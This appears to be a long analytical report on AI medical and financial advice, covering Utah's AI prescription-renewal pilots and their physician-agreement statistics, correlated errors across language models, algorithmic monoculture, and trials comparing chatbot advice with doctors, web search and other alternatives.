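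If the results covered 250 requests, about 180 would be recommended renewals, and the 91% would have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The 3% that neither physician supported would be about five patients. Those cases matter most, because it is stronger evidence of an error when two physicians independently think the AI had too little information than when only one does. At that rate, a service that issued 10,000 renewals would issue 300 that neither physician would support.

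State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comes close to claiming that the AI and a clinician are interchangeable, but the slides give no figures. The published data allow a rough check. If a second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, had questioned 9 in every 100, the two might have questioned only 3 of the same renewals. Each would then have questioned 6 that the other approved, so they would have disagreed with each other on 12, while each would have disagreed with the AI on only 9.

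On those assumptions, the officials' claim is true for recommended renewals. But the comparison covers only requests the AI recommended approving, so the claim would be equally true of a system that approved all of them without asking any questions. The assumptions may also be wrong, particularly if the second physicians knew what the first had decided. A proper test would have two independent physicians judge a random sample of all requests, without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers.

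Some disagreements are also more serious than others. An unnecessary referral means a delay and an extra appointment for the patient, while an unsafe renewal can cause harm, which is why the state welcomed the AI's caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might raise overall agreement while also increasing the number of unsafe renewals, so the state would need to track the two kinds of disagreement separately.

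The evidence on harm was reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each case of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

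### What renewals usually look like

Doctors who renew prescriptions don't always review the case as carefully as Doctronic's physicians may have. In May 2026 Utah considered whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the question partly by describing ordinary practice. Clinicians covering for colleagues often work through queues of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people whose earlier records they can't see. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and in Utah that refill can last 30 days.

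The office argued that requiring a full record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet. But it warned in the same memorandum that these services are "not interchangeable" with Doctronic's. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Old test results are also most useful in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office conceded that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review each renewal are limited.

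The 91% figure compares the AI with a physician asked to check its work, while the argument about medical records compares it with a clinician hurrying through a queue. The AI could do worse than the checking physician and still make fewer mistakes than the hurried clinician, but the memorandum cites no error rate for ordinary renewals. Researchers could measure one by giving the same requests to clinicians working through their normal queues and having independent physicians judge both the AI's decisions and the clinicians'.

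In the end the office compromised. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but patients can decline both if they give a reason. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah's adults have no regular doctor, and a strict requirement would have shut out many of them.

The office justified the compromise partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in its own memorandum, the office mentions that kidney tests are relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. Records may therefore matter more for the permitted drugs than the office's argument suggests.

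The memorandum's other changes address the severity of errors, which an overall agreement rate doesn't measure. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about such drugs. Their knowledge of which mistakes could kill someone was more useful here than a more precise agreement rate.

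### The physicians' objections

Physicians objected to the pilot from the start. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that claims of accuracy "do not replace clinical judgment". In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension. The Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. Patients who keep renewing without that check might stay on outdated treatment for years.

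State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, and invites the board to examine the concordance rates. This answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but it was a weaker answer to the board's wider concern because concordance rates don't show what happens to patients once physicians stop checking.

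The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems, causes medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could inflate the agreement rate.

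Professional bodies have an interest in keeping their members in control of prescribing, but the statistical objection doesn't depend on their motives. Others raised it too. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, noted in March that there was little evidence from before the launch and that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since commissioned one.

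### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved an AI from Nolla Health that can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

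The state learned from some of the criticism. The memorandum had objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output and provides for state-vetted outside auditors. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes independent evaluation as part of a wider set of pilots that also includes physical therapy after childbirth.

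Physicians will approve prescriptions in advance for only 100 patients, compared with 250 in the Doctronic pilot, even though a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a renewal usually doesn't. If they find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 250 patients, the limit would be 1.2%. Checking 100 patients may be reasonable for acne creams, which can do less damage than a blood thinner, but it would be too few for drugs where a 3% rate of serious errors is unacceptable.

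## What changes when one AI replaces many separate advisers?

An AI can be as accurate as the doctors it replaces and still change who gets bad advice. Suppose 100 patients with the same unusual symptoms each see a different doctor, and each doctor has an 80% chance of recognising the disease. About 20 patients get the wrong diagnosis, but most of them would get the right one from a second doctor. Now suppose all 100 ask one AI that recognises 80% of such diseases and always gives the same answer to the same symptoms. They all get the right diagnosis unless their disease is among the 20% the AI misses, in which case they all get the wrong one and asking again doesn't help.

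### How shared errors weaken a majority vote

Several opinions are worth more than one only if the advisers make at least some of their mistakes on different cases. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and a client follows the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6%. If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right in only 80%.

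Human experts fall between these extremes. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and each adviser is right on 90% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each adviser is right on only 40%. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three is now right 84.8% of the time.

| Advisers' errors | Correlation | Majority right | All three wrong |
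|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Partly shared | 0.25 | 84.8% | 4.4% |
| Identical | 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

A correlation of 0 means two advisers err on the same case no more often than chance predicts, and a correlation of 1 means they always err together. On the hard cases alone, following the majority lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%, because most advisers are usually wrong about those cases.

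### Pooling diagnoses

Doctors' errors are independent enough for pooling their diagnoses to help. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each user had worked alone and submitted a ranked list of possible diseases. The researchers combined the lists of randomly chosen users, giving one point to each person's first choice, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third and so on. They counted a list as right if its top three included the correct diagnosis.

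Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in 75%, groups of five in 80% and groups of nine in 86%. Pooling also made up for a lack of specialist training. Specialists were right in 66% of 166 cases from their own field, while groups of two people from other fields were right in 78%.

When a question has many possible answers, a group can get it right even if most of its members are wrong. There are hundreds of possible wrong diagnoses, so the wrong votes are split among them, and the right diagnosis can win with three votes out of nine. Combining votes also helps with yes-or-no decisions, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent decisions on mammograms and found more cancers, with fewer false alarms, than single radiologists did.

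Pooling advisers' judgments can do harm when some advisers are much less accurate than others. In 2016 a team led by Ralf Kurvers analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a group could beat its best member only if its members were about equally accurate. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

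For the same reason, a very accurate AI could do worse in an equal vote with two ordinary doctors than on its own. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. The study combined physicians' answers with those of five language models on 2,133 cases from the same online platform. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

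The mixture worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When two models were both wrong, they named the same wrong disease more often than a model and a physician did. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, and physicians may have less to add to today's more accurate ones. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, where very easy cases are probably more common than on the platform.

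### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies share many of their errors, so asking several of them does not give people fully separate opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

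Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Test writers often choose wrong options that will tempt people, so people who get a question wrong would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. The study did not measure how often this happens.

Later studies have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

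For *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers to a question was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. A standard formula shows how much such overlap costs. When people average the judgments of n advisers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, those advisers are worth

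n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At 0.42, six advisers are worth about 1.9 independent ones. At 0.25, the level in the example of partly shared errors, they are worth 2.7. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were also less accurate.

The gap between models and people may be larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the 0.77 probably comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human range also comes from different research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

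Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations predicted. No vote among the models could have solved those 17. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one was right 96.7% of the time. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to trust for each question, but none closed more than a small part of that gap.

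Some shared failures may be errors in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

There is also evidence that models fail differently. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 medical cases on which each model did worst. The average overlap implies that two models shared only about 39 of their 100. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that voting by groups of models chosen for their diversity produced fewer wrong answers than voting by equally capable groups on all ten tests. The difference was usually less than two wrong answers per 100 questions.

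### How a better algorithm can make decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring the best remaining applicant. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

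A made-up example shows how the loss arises. Three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best applicant last 40% of the time and otherwise ranks everyone correctly. The algorithm makes the same mistake 17% of the time.

| Who ranks the applicants | Both firms overlook the best applicant | Average value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate recruiters | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 13.4 |
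| One shared algorithm | 17% | 13.3 |
| One recruiter and the algorithm | 0.4 × 0.17 = 6.8% | 14.3 |

The algorithm makes fewer than half as many mistakes as a recruiter, yet the firms do slightly worse when both use it than when both use recruiters. Neither firm would want to switch back to a recruiter on its own, because the average quality of its hires would fall from 6.65 to about 6.59. The two firms together do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but each would rather be the one with the algorithm.

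The loss is tiny in this example and disappears if the algorithm overlooks the best applicant less than 16% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem also applies only partly to advice, because two patients can both receive a correct diagnosis, while two firms can't hire the same applicant. Patients lose something similar only if they would otherwise have sought a second opinion, or if another doctor would have noticed the mistake.

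A shared algorithm can also shut the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Many of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom separate human recruiters would also have rejected, so the difference overstates the harm.

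### What a single system does better

Most people ask only one adviser, so they gain little from the variety among the others. With a single AI, the advice they get no longer depends on which adviser they happen to see. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models and physicians rated preventive services for two patients. For one patient on a short visit, the median standard deviation was 0.55 for the models' ratings and 1.39 for the physicians'. Such consistency would also matter in finance, where Foerster and colleagues found that the risk a client takes depends partly on the adviser.

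A developer can also correct an AI's shared error for everyone with one update. Most tax preparers in GAO's 2014 test left out side income, and correcting that error across the profession would require reaching each preparer separately. A shared error may also be easier to spot, because the same mistake appears in many records.

These advantages depend on someone noticing the error. Disagreement is often the first sign that something is wrong, and there will be less of it if everyone consults the same system. An update can also introduce a new mistake for every user at once. Developers and regulators would therefore need to test each version on cases whose answers they have established without the AI.

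### Asking the same AI twice

Current models are not perfectly consistent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models twice on the same questions about breathing and lung problems. *Large language models for late-life depression* did the same with questions about depression in older people.

| Questions | Model | Pairs of answers | Clinically consistent | Contradictory |
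|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing and lungs | ChatGPT-5.5 | 150 | 94% | 0.7% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 150 | 89% | 2.0% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 150 | 85% | 3.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| | Gemini | 30 | 83% | 3.3% |
| | Doubao | 30 | 73% | 6.7% |

Answers also depend on the question's wording. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about tissue slides did not measurably change the accuracy of four AI systems, but it changed 8 to 23% of their answers. An accuracy score can't reveal these changes, because the newly wrong answers and the newly right ones cancel out. Asking in a different language may matter less. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found no clear difference between English and French for OpenAI's o3, although some older models did worse in French.

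Models' answers vary more on questions without a clear right answer. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four hospital decisions to six models, five times each. One decision was whether to give blood to a heart patient whose haemoglobin was just below the usual threshold. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and decision, the model gave the same recommendation every time. In 6, two of the five runs disagreed with the other three. The six models also disagreed on every decision. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* found conflicting conclusions in 5 of 27 sets of repeated requests for opinions on medical liability, mostly in the most complex cases.

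Replacing many advisers with one AI should remove the luck of which adviser a person gets, but some luck returns if the AI answers the same question differently each time. This variation doesn't reproduce the range of opinion among doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models each decided a set of clinical cases ten times. Eleven of them gave the same decision all ten times on at least half the cases. The models' answers varied no more on cases that divided physicians than on others, so someone who asked a model repeatedly would not learn which decisions physicians disagree about.

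Asking the same model again is also a poor check on whether its first answer was right. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those agreed answers were wrong, so the model was unanimously wrong on about 8% of all questions. Even if each answer had a 50% chance of being wrong, eight independent answers would all be wrong only 0.4% of the time.

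Larger and newer models also gain little from repetition. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 11 models each diagnosed 207 radiology cases three times. Choosing the correct answer whenever any of the three was correct would have solved at most 11 more cases than the majority vote did. In *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, ChatGPT-5 answered several questions 30 times for each of 30 dental cases. On one question it was right less than 5% of the time, so a majority vote could have been right in at most 2 of the 30 cases.

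High consistency in a model may even be a warning sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat known medical mistakes when researchers presented the same situation in a different form. But consistency did not predict which topics a given model would get wrong. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studied older models, found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy.

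Challenging an answer detects errors somewhat better than repeating the question. Wang and colleagues had their model search for evidence against its unanimous answers and then answer again. Wrong answers changed 14 to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% for right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning that the original answer may have been wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

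### Keeping a second opinion independent

A doctor and an AI may catch more of each other's mistakes than two AIs would, but only if neither copies the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a trial in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Doctors also copy AI, and in another trial the paper cites, physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they saw incorrect AI recommendations. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

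Even independently developed advisers can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, researchers ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a computer program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs can be hard for every program, just as some breast tumours are hard for both radiologists and AI to find.

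Amoei and colleagues therefore want each hospital to measure how much clinician and AI errors overlap on its own cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 80, the AI alone on 60, and both on 15. The clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%), about half the 15 in the example. The AI is still right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. To benefit, the hospital must work out who is right whenever the two disagree. Amoei and colleagues would send those cases to a second clinician.

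Most hospitals could detect a large overlap but could not rule out a modest one, because that takes far more cases. Suppose a hospital accepts an AI only if it can show that shared errors are at most 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. At the error rates in the example, an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

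## Does AI advice leave people better off than what they would otherwise get?

Good advice helps a person only if it leads them to do something better than they would have done without it. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would otherwise have searched the web, waited or done nothing. A chatbot that gives much worse advice than a doctor can still help them, but it can harm someone who would otherwise have gone to the doctor.

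### When a weaker adviser is good enough

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot about a symptom and then decide whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. 65% choose correctly, compared with 50% if they had searched the web or relied on their own judgment instead, and 85% if they had seen a doctor.

| People who would otherwise have seen a doctor | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with it | Change |
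|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 650 | +150 |
| 100 | 535 | 650 | +115 |
| 600 | 710 | 650 | −60 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 650 | −200 |

If d is the share who skip a doctor's visit because of the chatbot, then

change = (1 − d) × (65% − 50%) − d × (85% − 65%)

The gains and losses cancel out when d is about 43%. But people who were planning to see a doctor are probably more seriously ill than the rest. If a mistake does them five times as much harm as it does the others, the chatbot does more harm than good once d passes 13%.

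The example leaves out people who ask a chatbot and see a doctor anyway. A wrong answer is less likely to harm them, because the doctor may correct it. A chatbot can also help people if its answer leads them to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have.

### What people say they would have done

Most Americans who ask AI about their health do not use it to replace a doctor. In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 42% saw a mental health professional. About one in five users gave the cost of care as a major reason for asking AI, and about as many said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

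A smaller but not negligible share skip a visit. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 14% of recent users had done so in the past 30 days because of what an AI told them. The West Health-Gallup question specified a provider "you otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese put the national total at 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 25% of adults have ever used AI for health advice, because 14% of that group would be about 9 million.

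The 14% can't simply replace d in the example, because it is a share of people, not of questions. Someone who asked ten questions in a month may have skipped only one visit. Some of the skipped visits may also have been unnecessary, and people can misjudge what they would have done.

The alternative to AI advice also depends on income. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. The same chatbot could therefore help most of its poorer users while harming some of its richer ones.

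### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people choose better with a chatbot than with a web search, as they do in the example. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Two groups of doctors had supplied the correct answers.

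Three groups of participants each used a different language model from 2024. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
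| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |

Participants using any of the three models did much worse than the models alone. They chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not measurably different from the control group, and listed a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of listing a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

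Bean and colleagues conclude on the project's website that people are better off searching online or using their own judgment than asking a chatbot. This is true for naming a condition, but the chatbots made no clear difference to whether people chose the right action, which matters more to a patient.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and participants added more later in only 7 of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only a third of these were relevant, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. The wording of a message also affected the advice. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to get emergency care.

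The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache would. The control group also had the internet, so the study provides little evidence about people who would otherwise do nothing.

Bean and colleagues repeated the test with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Developers therefore can't rely on simulated patients, like those in the test of MIRA, to predict how well the public will do.

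Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the old models could already name conditions 95% of the time on their own. More medical knowledge would therefore not have fixed most of the problem with naming conditions, though better questioning might. The old models had more room to improve at choosing the right action, and at least one newer product still did badly at it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

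Google ran a larger trial with the public, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), and offered it to 5,960 American adults. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment were more likely to feel ready for it than people who used a plainer chatbot. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either chatbot was better than writing a list of questions on paper.

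### Trials against waiting, group therapy and children's books

Mental health trials have compared chatbots with a wider range of alternatives. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did. That is the right comparison for someone who faces months without treatment, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could replace a therapist.

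A 2026 trial used a more demanding comparison, face-to-face group therapy. Distressed university students who used an AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers still thought AI was best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

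Access to a chatbot doesn't always help, even when the alternative offers no medical advice. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, describes a trial with 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half got a maternal health chatbot and half got monthly children's books. After a year, the groups did not differ measurably in anxiety, depression or emergency visits. The margins of error rule out an average improvement of much more than one point on either the 21-point anxiety scale or the 27-point depression scale. But participants did not have to be anxious or depressed to join, so many may have had little room to improve.

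### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of these officers, at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, to work with or without an AI tool. The tool used GPT-4o to read the officers' notes as they typed and warn them of possible mistakes. This trial followed real patients, unlike the trials that gave physicians AI help with written cases, and its control group received the care that all the patients would have had without the tool.

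The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officer did not. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. A ratio below 1 means the result was less common with AI.

| Result | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
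| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |

The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference in raw failure rates, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Either way, the trial found no clear effect on treatment failure. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

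The tool may have improved officers' notes more than their care. Reviewers judged diagnoses and plans from the written record, so the tool could have raised scores by prompting officers to write more, without changing what patients received. The trial found no measurable difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Officers also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57%. As with Bean and colleagues' participants, much of the value of the AI's advice was lost because people's decisions didn't fully reflect it.

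Even if officers had followed every warning, the effect would have been hard to detect, because most patients recover whatever the officer does. Suppose 10% of patients get the wrong treatment and 1 in 20 of those gets worse as a result. Wrong treatment then causes 5 failures per 1,000 patients, and an AI that halved the errors would prevent 2.5 of them. If the overall failure rate were 2%, it would fall to 1.75%. A trial would need about 46,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

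Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who "would have just gone home." An infant sent home with an undiagnosed defect might easily have seemed well two weeks later, and so would not have counted as a treatment failure.

### Advice about money

Some of the best evidence that AI can leave people better off comes from complaints about banks and other financial firms. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed complaints filed with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After ChatGPT's release, firms offered compensation or another remedy for 49.3% of complaints that were probably written with AI, compared with 39.9% of those that probably were not.

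People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used differences between areas in internet access and home language to estimate the effect of AI itself. Their estimate of 6.9 percentage points assumes that these differences affect a firm's response only through AI use, which is plausible but hard to prove. In separate experiments, people playing complaint handlers were also more willing to offer a remedy when AI had improved the writing without changing the facts.

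Here, customers without AI would have written their own complaints, and those who would have done badly were more likely to use it. AI helped by improving how they presented their complaints rather than by advising them better on whether to complain. The gain may shrink once most complaints are equally well written.

There is less evidence about investment advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The employees then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio from one of two 2024 AI models, and could change their own. Four in five changed theirs, typically moving about halfway towards the advice.

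About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one AI recommended 40 percentage points more in shares than another, its users would end up with roughly 15 points more. The choice of AI therefore affects how much risk a saver takes, much as Foerster and colleagues found for human advisers. The two groups did not differ measurably in return relative to risk. Since everyone got advice, the experiment can't show whether either group was better off than it would have been without any.

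Newer models may give better advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that following GPT-5.2 would lead people to hold more diversified funds, take less risk as they age and keep larger emergency savings. These estimates assume that people follow the advice, but Choi and colleagues' participants followed theirs only partway.

Without AI advice, drivers often rely on a garage that sells them unnecessary work, as garages did in about 30% of Schneider's visits. Researchers could lend drivers cars with a planted fault, give half of them access to a chatbot, and compare what they pay and whether the car starts afterwards.

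### Which outcome should decide

The Kenyan trial can be reported as a success or a failure, depending on the outcome. The University of Birmingham announced it as *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but according to the published abstract, the tool did not reduce treatment failure. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same clinic network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

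Health researchers distinguish between process measures, such as a correct diagnosis, and outcome measures, such as recovery. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician argues for measuring outcomes. Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, sometimes without helping patients, and Ranji worries that AI developers will repeat the mistake. Most claims that AI outperforms doctors rest on tasks such as diagnosis, often with simulated patients.

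Agweyu and colleagues are less sure that patient outcomes can answer this question. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, but they are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest effect could take more than 100,000 patients. By the time a trial that large finished, the model it tested might no longer be in use. Measures for a single disease are easier to study but miss most of what a general tool does.

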